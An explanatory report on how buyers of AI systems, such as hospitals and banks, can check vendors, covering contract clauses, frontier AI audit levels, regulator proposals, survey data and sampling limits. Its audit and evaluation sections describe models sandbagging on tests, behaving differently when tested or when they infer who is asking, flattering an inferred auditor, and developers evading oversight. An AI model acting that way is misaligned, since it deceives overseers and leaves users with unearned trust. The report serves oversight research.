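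**Test results** let the buyer compare the supplier's claims with evidence. The EU clauses call for dated test reports signed by the people responsible, and for measures and thresholds that the supplier sets in advance. The supplier must also test the system in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. This matters because a general score may be almost useless to a hospital. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a benchmark only gives a score, while a real evaluation starts by defining what "good" means in a given setting. An AI scribe could be "98% accurate" on a measure that treats a missing allergy and a misspelt street name as equal errors. Gowling WLG's *Procuring trust* advises buyers to agree on how the supplier will test accuracy in the buyer's own use, and what it will measure and report.

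**Notice of changes** matters because those tests may not apply after the vendor replaces the model. The Australian template allows the seller to use only an underlying model that the buyer has specified or approved. The seller must also get written approval before any change that would take the model outside the buyer's requirements, and a buyer that refuses may end the contract. But the template spells out requirements only for the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of the data. A newer version from the same developer could meet all of those and still leave more medications out of notes. To catch such a change, the hospital would have to write the exact version or a maximum error rate into its specification.

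The EU clauses require new documents and a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. The supplier carries out the assessment itself, so the hospital depends on the supplier's judgement about which changes count as substantial.

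**Incident notice** lets a customer learn of failures that other customers have had. If an AI scribe at a hospital in Leeds starts leaving allergies out of its notes whenever two people speak at once, a hospital in Bristol with the same product would want to know that day. Sellers using the Australian template must notify the buyer immediately if an AI incident has occurred or a hazard exists. The system must also have a "circuit breaker" that lets the buyer stop it at once. The template makes an exception for customised systems where the seller reasonably thinks that a sudden stop would do more irreversible harm than carrying on, but the seller must then contact the buyer immediately to agree what to do. The EU clauses are looser. A supplier with reason to think that its system breaks the terms must correct it and inform the buyer, but the clauses leave the procedures for reporting serious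 incidents to the supplier's own quality system.

**Audit rights** let a buyer check what the supplier has told it. A public body using the EU clauses may audit the supplier, itself or through an independent auditor, once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, let its staff be interviewed and open its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and normally covers the supplier's reasonable costs, but not if the audit finds a breach. The buyer may publish the conclusions and set a deadline for fixing any problems, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default.

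**Liability and indemnity** terms shift some of the cost of failure back to the seller. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The one in the EU clauses covers only claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", which probably would not include a claim by a patient harmed by a wrong note. The Australian template goes further by requiring the seller to ensure that the system does not harm anyone, except to the extent that the buyer contributed to the harm.

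When a vendor calls its system validated, Garland's test is to ask, "are you willing to underwrite the risk?" Even a no is useful, because a vendor usually knows more than its customers about how often its product fails. If it won't cover a particular kind of error, customers have a reason to look harder at that error. A refusal doesn't prove the product is bad, since a small company might refuse any liability that could bankrupt it.

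**Exit** terms make the other terms easier to enforce, since a clinic can't credibly threaten to leave a vendor if leaving would shut it down. Trowers & Hamlins recommend a right to terminate if the system proves unlawful, biased, unsafe or unreliable. The EU clauses require the supplier to hand over the system's logs when the contract ends, and the buyer's data sets in a common file format on request. The Australian template rules out automatic renewal of the cloud service.

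### Promises the software company cannot make alone

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. The hospital has a contract with the software company that sells the scribe, and the software company has another with the frontier developer. Unless the second contract contains a matching promise, which lawyers call a "back-to-back" term, the software company may be offering the hospital something it cannot deliver.

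| Term | What the software company can grant by itself | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Its prompts, its speech-to-text step, the name of the model it calls | How the developer trained the model and on what data |
| Test results | Error rates of the finished scribe | Results of the developer's own safety and security tests |
| Notice of changes | Changes to its prompts and its choice of model | Warning before the developer alters or withdraws the model |
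| Incident notice | Faults and breaches in its own product | News of faults that other customers found and of breaches at the developer |
| Audit rights | Access to its own offices, staff and records | Access to the developer's |
| Liability and indemnity | A promise to pay, as far as its money and insurance go | Reimbursement when the model caused the loss |
| Exit | Return of the hospital's data and an end to the service | Deletion of any copies the developer holds |

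The public templates have this problem too. According to a drafting note in the EU clauses, the article on data presupposes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to all the data used to develop the system. A company that rents access to a frontier model does not have the developer's training data. It would have to strike out the article, persuade the developer to take responsibility for it, or sign a statement it cannot check. The Australian terms for off-the-shelf AI also require the seller to identify and mitigate uncontrolled bias in the training data. EU law narrows the gap slightly by requiring model developers to give some documentation to companies that build on their models.

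Audit rights have the same limit. The EU clauses give the buyer access only to the supplier's premises and staff. An auditor could spend a week at the scribe company, reading every prompt and interviewing every engineer, without learning how the developer protects the model from theft.

Even basic facts about a supply chain can be hard to establish. Australia bans products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on federal government systems, and the template requires sellers to ensure that no banned AI system appears anywhere in the supply chain for what they provide. Mallesons' *The DTA’s model AI clauses* warns that sellers will need a way to demonstrate this and may not currently monitor their supply chains in a way that can be audited. A seller that struggles to prove whose models its suppliers use will find it much harder to prove how the developers trained them.

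When the developer refuses a term, the software company can refuse it too, or promise it anyway and carry the risk. The Australian template pushes sellers towards taking on that risk by making them fully responsible for the service, whether or not the buyer approved the underlying model. This gives the hospital one company to hold to account, and gives that company a strong motive to bargain with the developer or choose a different one. But the hospital learns nothing new about the model, and the promise is worth only what the seller can pay. A start-up with £2 million in assets and insurance cannot pay a £10 million claim in full.

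A hospital can buy access to a model directly from the developer, as Singapore General Hospital did for the scribe it wrote itself. It can then ask the developer for each term without an intermediary, but it also has to test and maintain the tool, which a software company would otherwise do. Whether the hospital buys from the developer or a software company, an ordinary purchase contract covers only the product on sale. Unless the parties add such a term, the contract gives the hospital no obvious claim to information about a more powerful model that the developer is still using only in-house.

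### Buyers who cannot use the answers

A customer can win every term it asks for and still gain little if its staff cannot understand the documents. The techUK workshop found that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement professionals do not know how to interpret them. According to the workshop, vendors' disclosures are also largely inadequate, and buyers lack either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. The criticism of disclosures is more credible because vendors took part and techUK represents technology companies, but a half-day discussion cannot show how widespread the problem is.

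Large buyers have the same difficulty. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* cites a 2025 inquiry by Parliament's Defence Committee, which found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to acquire. CSIS concludes that without technically capable buyers, UK Defence cannot meaningfully apply its own assurance requirements when it buys AI.

The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* goes further. It argues that public buyers are not well placed to "regulate by contract", and that governments should not rely on them alone to keep public-sector AI trustworthy. A procurement officer has a budget to keep and a department waiting for its software. The officer may also have to judge an AI scribe one month and a payroll system the next, whereas a regulator could specialise.

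Supporters of procurement can answer part of this. Buyers can scale their checks to the risk, as AI Forum New Zealand suggests. Participants in the techUK workshop saw progress towards certifying individual products, which would let a buyer rely on someone else's examination. The EU clauses allow a public body to publish its audit findings and share a system's technical documentation. Without such sharing, 200 hospitals that use the same AI scribe would each have to pay for a separate audit of the same company.

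## The case for outside oversight, and the case against it

If one independent examiner looked inside a frontier developer and published its conclusion, customers would not each have to audit the company themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for this. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if developers adopted the plan. The paper also relies heavily on lessons from other industries, because audits of this kind barely existed when it was published in January 2026.

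### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more, but some details are trade secrets or private data about users, and others are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a developer stops its model from helping to build a biological weapon would also show an attacker which safeguards to get around, and developers already withhold parts of their threat analysis for this reason.

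Only an expert can judge much of the rest. Suppose a developer publishes a test in which its model failed to write working attack code. A hospital manager could not tell whether the testers tried hard to make the model succeed or gave it the tools a real attacker would have. Even an expert could not tell from the published document whether the developer had run the test ten times and reported the most reassuring result.

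Outside oversight requires someone who can see the confidential material, understand it, and report a conclusion that outsiders can use, and who has no stake in the verdict. In Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier AI audit, an independent body uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Accountants have long done something similar with company finances.

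A developer's own safety staff have the access and expertise to test its models, but their employer profits from releasing them early. Managers may press staff to narrow a test or sign off before a launch date, and even without pressure, a close-knit team can stop voicing doubts. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed, though nobody knows how much harm those fixes prevented.

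At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators typically had only the access of an ordinary user, and they tested a model once and did not retest it after updates. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what they examined and published.

Audits might also ease Akerlof's "lemons" problem. A credible audit lets a careful developer prove that it differs from a careless rival making the same claims, and it gives insurers information for setting premiums. Both benefits require that buyers and insurers can tell a thorough audit from a shallow one.

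### What an audit covers

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four areas of risk. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks, committing fraud or developing weapons. Unintended behaviour is harmful behaviour that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as deleting critical files or inventing medical information. Information security covers sabotage and theft of the model or users' data. Social effects arise from how people interact with AI, and include emotional dependence on a chatbot and encouragement of self-harm.

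A comparison with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database found that this list covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. That is reassuring about known problems, but the database will miss faults that developers kept quiet. The list also leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, so it would not help a hospital whose doctors forget how to write notes. Nor does it cover how customers use a model, which is left to separate assessments.

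The audit covers the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might examine a developer's best-known product while the developer also runs a riskier version, such as an internal research model with wider permissions. Even if the auditor tests the right model, the developer can later relax a safety filter or connect a new tool without altering the model itself.

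A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out when another program breaks the job into many small steps. And a company may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and a thief who copies a model can run it without the public version's filters.

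Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. A company that can't account for how it used its chips may not understand its own operations or may be hiding something. How the company makes decisions affects how far an auditor can believe its documents. An auditor can put little trust in a release checklist, for example, if staff say in interviews that managers fill it in after the launch.

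### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on a statement such as "we found no serious problems", which can follow either a three-week check or a three-year inspection.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What an outsider may conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | The system showed no glaring problem under standard tests | The company may not do what its documents say; harder testing might reveal dangerous abilities |
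| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside key models; logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Faults in areas nobody sampled; hidden models; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The company is not hiding a training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion; compromised hardware |
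| AAL-4, very high | Permanent monitoring by several teams; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts what the company says. An evaluator might run a private set of tests to see whether a system helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, read an organisation chart and interview a few key staff. The auditor learns little about anything except the system tested, and the findings go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

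At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, which can expose a company that reported only its best results. It also looks for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and uses statistical signatures to check that the model it examined is the one customers receive. If the developer's rules require the safety team to approve each release, the auditor reads the records of a particular release and asks staff what happened. But the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.

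AAL-3 removes most of the need for that assumption. The auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and keeps a running account of the company's computing power. Because a large training run needs so many chips, a complete account makes it hard to train a large model in secret. Someone other than the developer must also pay the auditor.

AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat, such as a rival government. Independent teams would look for problems the others might miss, take sample chips apart to check for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Its intended uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

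At every level, the authors want the auditor's report to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, so that the conclusions lapse if the company changes something important. A company that refuses access without a good reason should expect the auditor to draw a negative conclusion.

Only the lower two levels are realistic now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 then infeasible, but thought that heavy investment starting soon might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access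 similar to that of employees. This could supply much of what AAL-2 requires, but it doesn't give evaluators the authority to examine whatever they choose.

The hardest part of the higher levels is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can check every document it receives without knowing whether others were withheld. The act it needs to detect may also be small, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Cryptography might eventually let a company prove facts about a model without revealing the model, but early trials of confidential testing have used only small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, a customer who reads a clean audit report still has to assume that the developer was not lying.

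The paper's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Even the largest cost would be minor for a leading developer.

### Who should hold the power

Most of the proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers would have outside experts do at least some of the testing. They differ more over who decides what counts as safe enough, and who can stop a developer that falls short.

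| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | How it could make a developer act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors with an "auditor of auditors" | A non-profit board, with final government approval | Accredited private firms and non-profits | Published findings; pressure from customers and insurers; any law that requires audits |
| Independent verification organisations | Government sets the outcomes | Expert bodies independent of industry | Depends on the law that creates them |
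| Self-regulatory body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The body, with government laboratories and outside auditors | At first, persuasion; later, no US release without a pass |
| State regulator | Government agencies | Government staff or examiners placed inside developers | Legal power to block a release or impose penalties |

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They also want to spread power beyond governments, which already regulate AI and manage its role in national security. To keep the auditors honest, they would copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. An AI version would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw credentials from those who do it badly. For this to work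 well, most of the board's members would have to be independent of frontier developers and audit firms, and Brundage and colleagues do ask for significant outside representation.

That board would discipline only auditors. Unless a law requires audits, developers would face only market pressure to undergo them, and that pressure has little effect on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not put selling products first. Auditors would also need a standard to audit against. The paper acknowledges that existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy and specify little about what it must contain, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak policy.

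Independent verification organisations would fill that gap by testing AI systems against outcomes that a government sets. A state might decide that a model must not give a novice meaningful help making a pathogen, and leave the experts to design the tests. Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, reports that bills to establish such bodies have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut. It also acknowledges problems in the market. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that customers have no standard way to vet an evaluator, that the field has no shared definition of independence, and that evaluators lack legal protection. Some firms sell badges after approving a limited demonstration, and Dave Garland, the property investor, dismissed these badges as marketing.

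#### The model from finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American brokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI equivalent in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Industry would provide most of the money, because good staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

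Hassabis's proposal is narrower than the audit that Brundage and colleagues want. It centres on a model that is about to go on sale, which the developer may already have used internally for months. Hassabis would encourage developers to maintain strong internal security and vet key staff, but he would require testing only at release.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (23 July), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support the general idea and list ways it could fail. They compare a testing body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose separating the jobs, with neutral money for writing the standards, industry money for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work running the tests. Developers would have to commit money and access together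 for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA protects its independence by requiring more public governors than industry governors. That requirement may not last, because FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026). The public majority dates from an enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor, so even the model for the AI body has had trouble staying independent of its members.

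Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped for an AI body by the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was soon considering something similar. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but the effort lost momentum, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* links the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

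The three companies plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they plan to do this without government oversight. SAFA would then be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would lack the federal supervisor that backs FINRA's rules. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that such bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

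#### A regulator with power from the start

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block a dangerous release from the first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

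*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy outline, proposes an even larger role for the state. Federal agencies and national laboratories would sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear hazards. Independent examiners would work on site at developers, as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

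A state regulator could demand documents that a private auditor can only request. It could also act against a developer that had no customers to lose. But its strength would depend on the government in power. An administration that thought the dangers exaggerated could appoint a passive regulator or cut its funding, and another might use its control over model approvals for political ends. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of their oversight board because they worry about capture by a single government.

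### Competition with China

The White House argues that slowing down would give China an advantage in the AI race, Nguyen reported in September for the Council on Foreign Relations. The argument has some force, because American rules would not stop developers in China from training new models, and they could catch up while American models waited for approval. The United States could end up with safer models but less influence over the AI that everyone else uses. Olson (2026) adds in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people expect China to join a voluntary slowdown. Some American companies already save money by using Chinese open-weight models, and might resist if new rules restricted those models.

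Supporters can reply that an audit need not pause development, because auditors can do much of their work while it continues. Hassabis's review would last no more than 30 days. An audit would also examine information security, and a developer may lose its lead much faster if a foreign spy copies its best model than if it waits a month. Nguyen argues that credible assurances would give American AI a competitive advantage, but he bases this on the judgement of executives at the Council's meetings and offers no sales figures.

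These replies do less to answer the worry about where audits might lead. Hassabis says his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough. Nguyen and colleagues also concede that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want the body to decide how it will handle classified findings before it has any.

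### Rules that suit the largest companies

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, has dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley say a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals would also benefit Anthropic's business in the long run.

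The cost of compliance could have the same effect, even without bad intent. A $1 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic, which in September was expected to seek a stock-market valuation of $2 trillion, according to Olson. The same audit would use 5% of the cash of a start-up with $20 million in the bank. Developers of open-weight models also have reason to worry, because they cannot recall a model or change its safeguards once other people have downloaded it. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will set terms of entry that these developers had little part in writing.

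Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier from oversight, which would spare most start-ups and universities. He also wants open-source representatives on the board. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and they oppose giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit. Nguyen and colleagues would not let developers fund standard-setting at all.

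An exemption protects a small company only until it becomes a serious competitor, and whoever sets the threshold decides when that happens. This is a good reason not to let companies already above the threshold set it. It is a weaker reason to have no audits, since letting developers judge themselves also suits the largest ones. The objectors have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and Meta trains its own models.

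### Too few experts

Few people can carry out the audits. Much of the expertise is inside the developers, and many of the specialists who might check them own shares in frontier companies. Governments have trouble matching the industry's pay. Some of the people planning SAFA doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. If a law suddenly required an audit of every frontier developer, unqualified firms might rush to meet the demand.

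Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and combining small specialist teams under a lead auditor. Someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job but not run the audit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, and rules that would make evaluation a career instead of a step toward a job at a developer.

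These measures would take time, and Brundage and colleagues admit that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages people to cut corners. But the shortage of auditors is an even bigger problem for customers who want to judge a developer themselves. Five good teams could audit five developers, but 5,000 hospitals could not each find a team.

### Passing without being safe

An auditor can complete every step and still miss the danger. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in scandal after auditors had approved their accounts. Under Goodhart's law, once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it stood for. For example, a developer that knows its model must refuse 500 particular questions can train it to refuse just those 500. Standards also tend to take years to change, while AI models change within months.

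The public may also read too much into a passed audit. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap." Many people think an audit guarantees there was no fraud, which is more than auditors promise. A hospital that took "audited" to mean "safe" might check its AI scribe's notes less carefully, even if the audit never covered medical notes.

Supporters of outside oversight suggest several ways to keep it from becoming box-ticking. Auditors can keep their tests secret, replace them often, choose their own methods, and follow up anything suspicious. An oversight board can have a second auditor repeat some of the work. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and would state that early results are provisional. These precautions should make a pass harder to fake, though nobody has yet tried them on frontier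 developers at scale.

Outside tests do not by themselves make a developer act on a failure. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants a duty to fix faults, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a clear division of responsibilities. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body would have no power to stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

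## What customers can learn about a model they did not build

Outside scrutiny of AI developers is less valuable the more customers can find out about a model themselves. Banks are a good test case because few hospitals or local councils could check a model better than they can. Regulators have long expected banks to check the mathematical models behind their lending and trading, and banks employ specialists to do so.

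### What banks know about the AI they buy

The best recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, and 105 completed the full questionnaire.

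Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that these firms reported. They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the regulators defined materiality as a system's impact, judged for example by the number of customers it affects or its possible effect on the firm's solvency.

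The regulators cautioned that differences in scope and respondents limit comparisons between the surveys. The mix of systems has also changed. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that highly material systems fell from 16% of the total to about 7%, although their number rose. Firms therefore reported more bought-in systems in important roles than before, but part of that increase may reflect how many firms responded (118 in 2024).

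Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The gap is more likely to come from firms having less information about the systems they bought than from a general lack of expertise, because the same group of firms answered about both kinds of system.

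The firms rated their own knowledge, and people may overrate how well they understand something they built. The figures also cover more than frontier models. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems, and many of the rest were presumably older kinds of software, such as fraud detectors. The share of banks with deep knowledge of a frontier model could therefore be higher or lower than 24%.

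Banks' usual methods for checking models don't transfer well to AI they buy from vendors. In model risk management, specialists who did not build a model challenge its data, assumptions and design before the bank relies on it. They can do this for the bank's own credit model because they have access to the code and can rerun the calculations. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying these principles to vendors' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

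Banks are partly responsible for what they don't know about the AI systems they use, because they can monitor what a system does on their own premises without the developer's permission. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews of their systems.

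Firms limit what AI may do. Among those that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. While 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades or starting payments. Such limits protect a bank less as it gives the model more to do, so a bank that wants the benefits of autonomous agents will eventually need to know more about them.

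### What developers publish

A customer that can't examine a model can at least read what its developer has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much it discloses. Its 100 indicators cover the resources used to build a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks), the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, using AI agents to help with the search and checking each item by hand.

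The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI and Midjourney both scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that they disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were all in a middle group that averaged 36.

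The fall from 58 to 40 may overstate how much more secretive companies have become. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. Four companies were also new to the Index, including the two that came last. Still, some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, and Anthropic's by 5.

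Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Without this information, a hospital can't tell whether a model's training data included many consultations with elderly patients or people who speak through an interpreter, or how often other hospitals have had trouble with the same model.

Developers publish more about their tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may score well because it saw the questions during training. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing with its own recordings that have never been public, which makes its small test more informative in this respect than a famous benchmark.

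The Index measures openness, not safety. A company could earn points by clearly describing a poor practice, and a secretive company could still be careful. But IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose most of the information the Index covers. IBM may find this easier than its rivals because it doesn't compete to build the most capable models and probably has fewer trade secrets to protect. The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models scored, and both companies have since released newer ones.

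### What a clean test result proves

Hospitals can also test the tool themselves. Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 randomly chosen notes from its AI scribe, ten times as many as in the earlier example, and finds no serious errors. By the same 3/*n* rule, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that no more than about one in 1,000 notes has a serious error. A million notes could still include 1,000 with serious errors, or none, and the hospital cannot tell which from its 3,000 checks.

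A much better guarantee takes far more checking. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a note with its recording, 3,000 checks take 250 hours. Ruling out an error rate above one in a million would take three million checks with no errors found, or 250,000 hours, which is more than 100 doctors working full time could do in a year.

Even the 0.1% figure is less reliable if the notes are not a random sample of real use, the reviewers miss a serious error, or the tool changes.

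| What goes wrong | Effect on 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|
| Reviewers notice only half of the serious errors | The limit doubles, to about 0.2% |
| The errors occur only in consultations with an interpreter, which make up 2% of the total | Only about 60 checks are relevant, so up to 5% of those notes could contain a serious error |
| The error needs a circumstance that arises once in 100,000 consultations | There is a 97% chance that the sample doesn't include it at all |
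| The hospital runs 30 recordings through the tool 100 times each | The tool could still fail on up to about 10% of new recordings |

Customers could do better by pooling their results. If 200 hospitals used the same scribe with the same settings, and each found no serious errors in 3,000 random notes, their combined 600,000 notes would lower the limit to about five serious errors per million notes. The hospitals could do this without the developer's help, but they would need a common definition of a serious error and some way to stop hospitals from reporting only their good results.

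An outside auditor that can only question a model and read its answers needs as many tests as a hospital does to draw the same conclusion. Any advantage the auditor has must come from better-chosen tests or from access to something other than the answers.

### Tests that do not resemble use

Models often behave differently in tests than they do with real users. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared models' answers in standard tests, where each question comes with no history, with the answers 800 people got when they asked ChatGPT or Gemini questions from their own accounts. The same model could give markedly different answers to the same question in a test, in one user's chat and in another's. This matters most for products that remember earlier conversations. A hospital that tests a new assistant in an empty account may learn little about how it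 will behave after a doctor has used it for six months.

Test results also depend on how questions are worded. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would admit to being AI. When asked directly, the text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. If the same is true of other behaviour, a buyer who compares two products with a handful of stock questions may get results that depend more on the wording than on the products.

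Some differences in how well a model works depend on the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara studied how three models' accuracy, truthfulness and refusals changed with a user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. They found that the models did worse for people with weaker English or less education. An employer that let only its head-office staff test a chatbot could miss this.

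A model's answers may also depend on who is testing it. Researchers often measure political bias with fixed questionnaires, which typically place frontier models on the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that these results partly reflect the model adapting its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking. In work with Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found more generally that models can behave differently depending on who they infer the user is (*User awareness in frontier models*). The average differences were small, and the models rarely mentioned them in their written reasoning.

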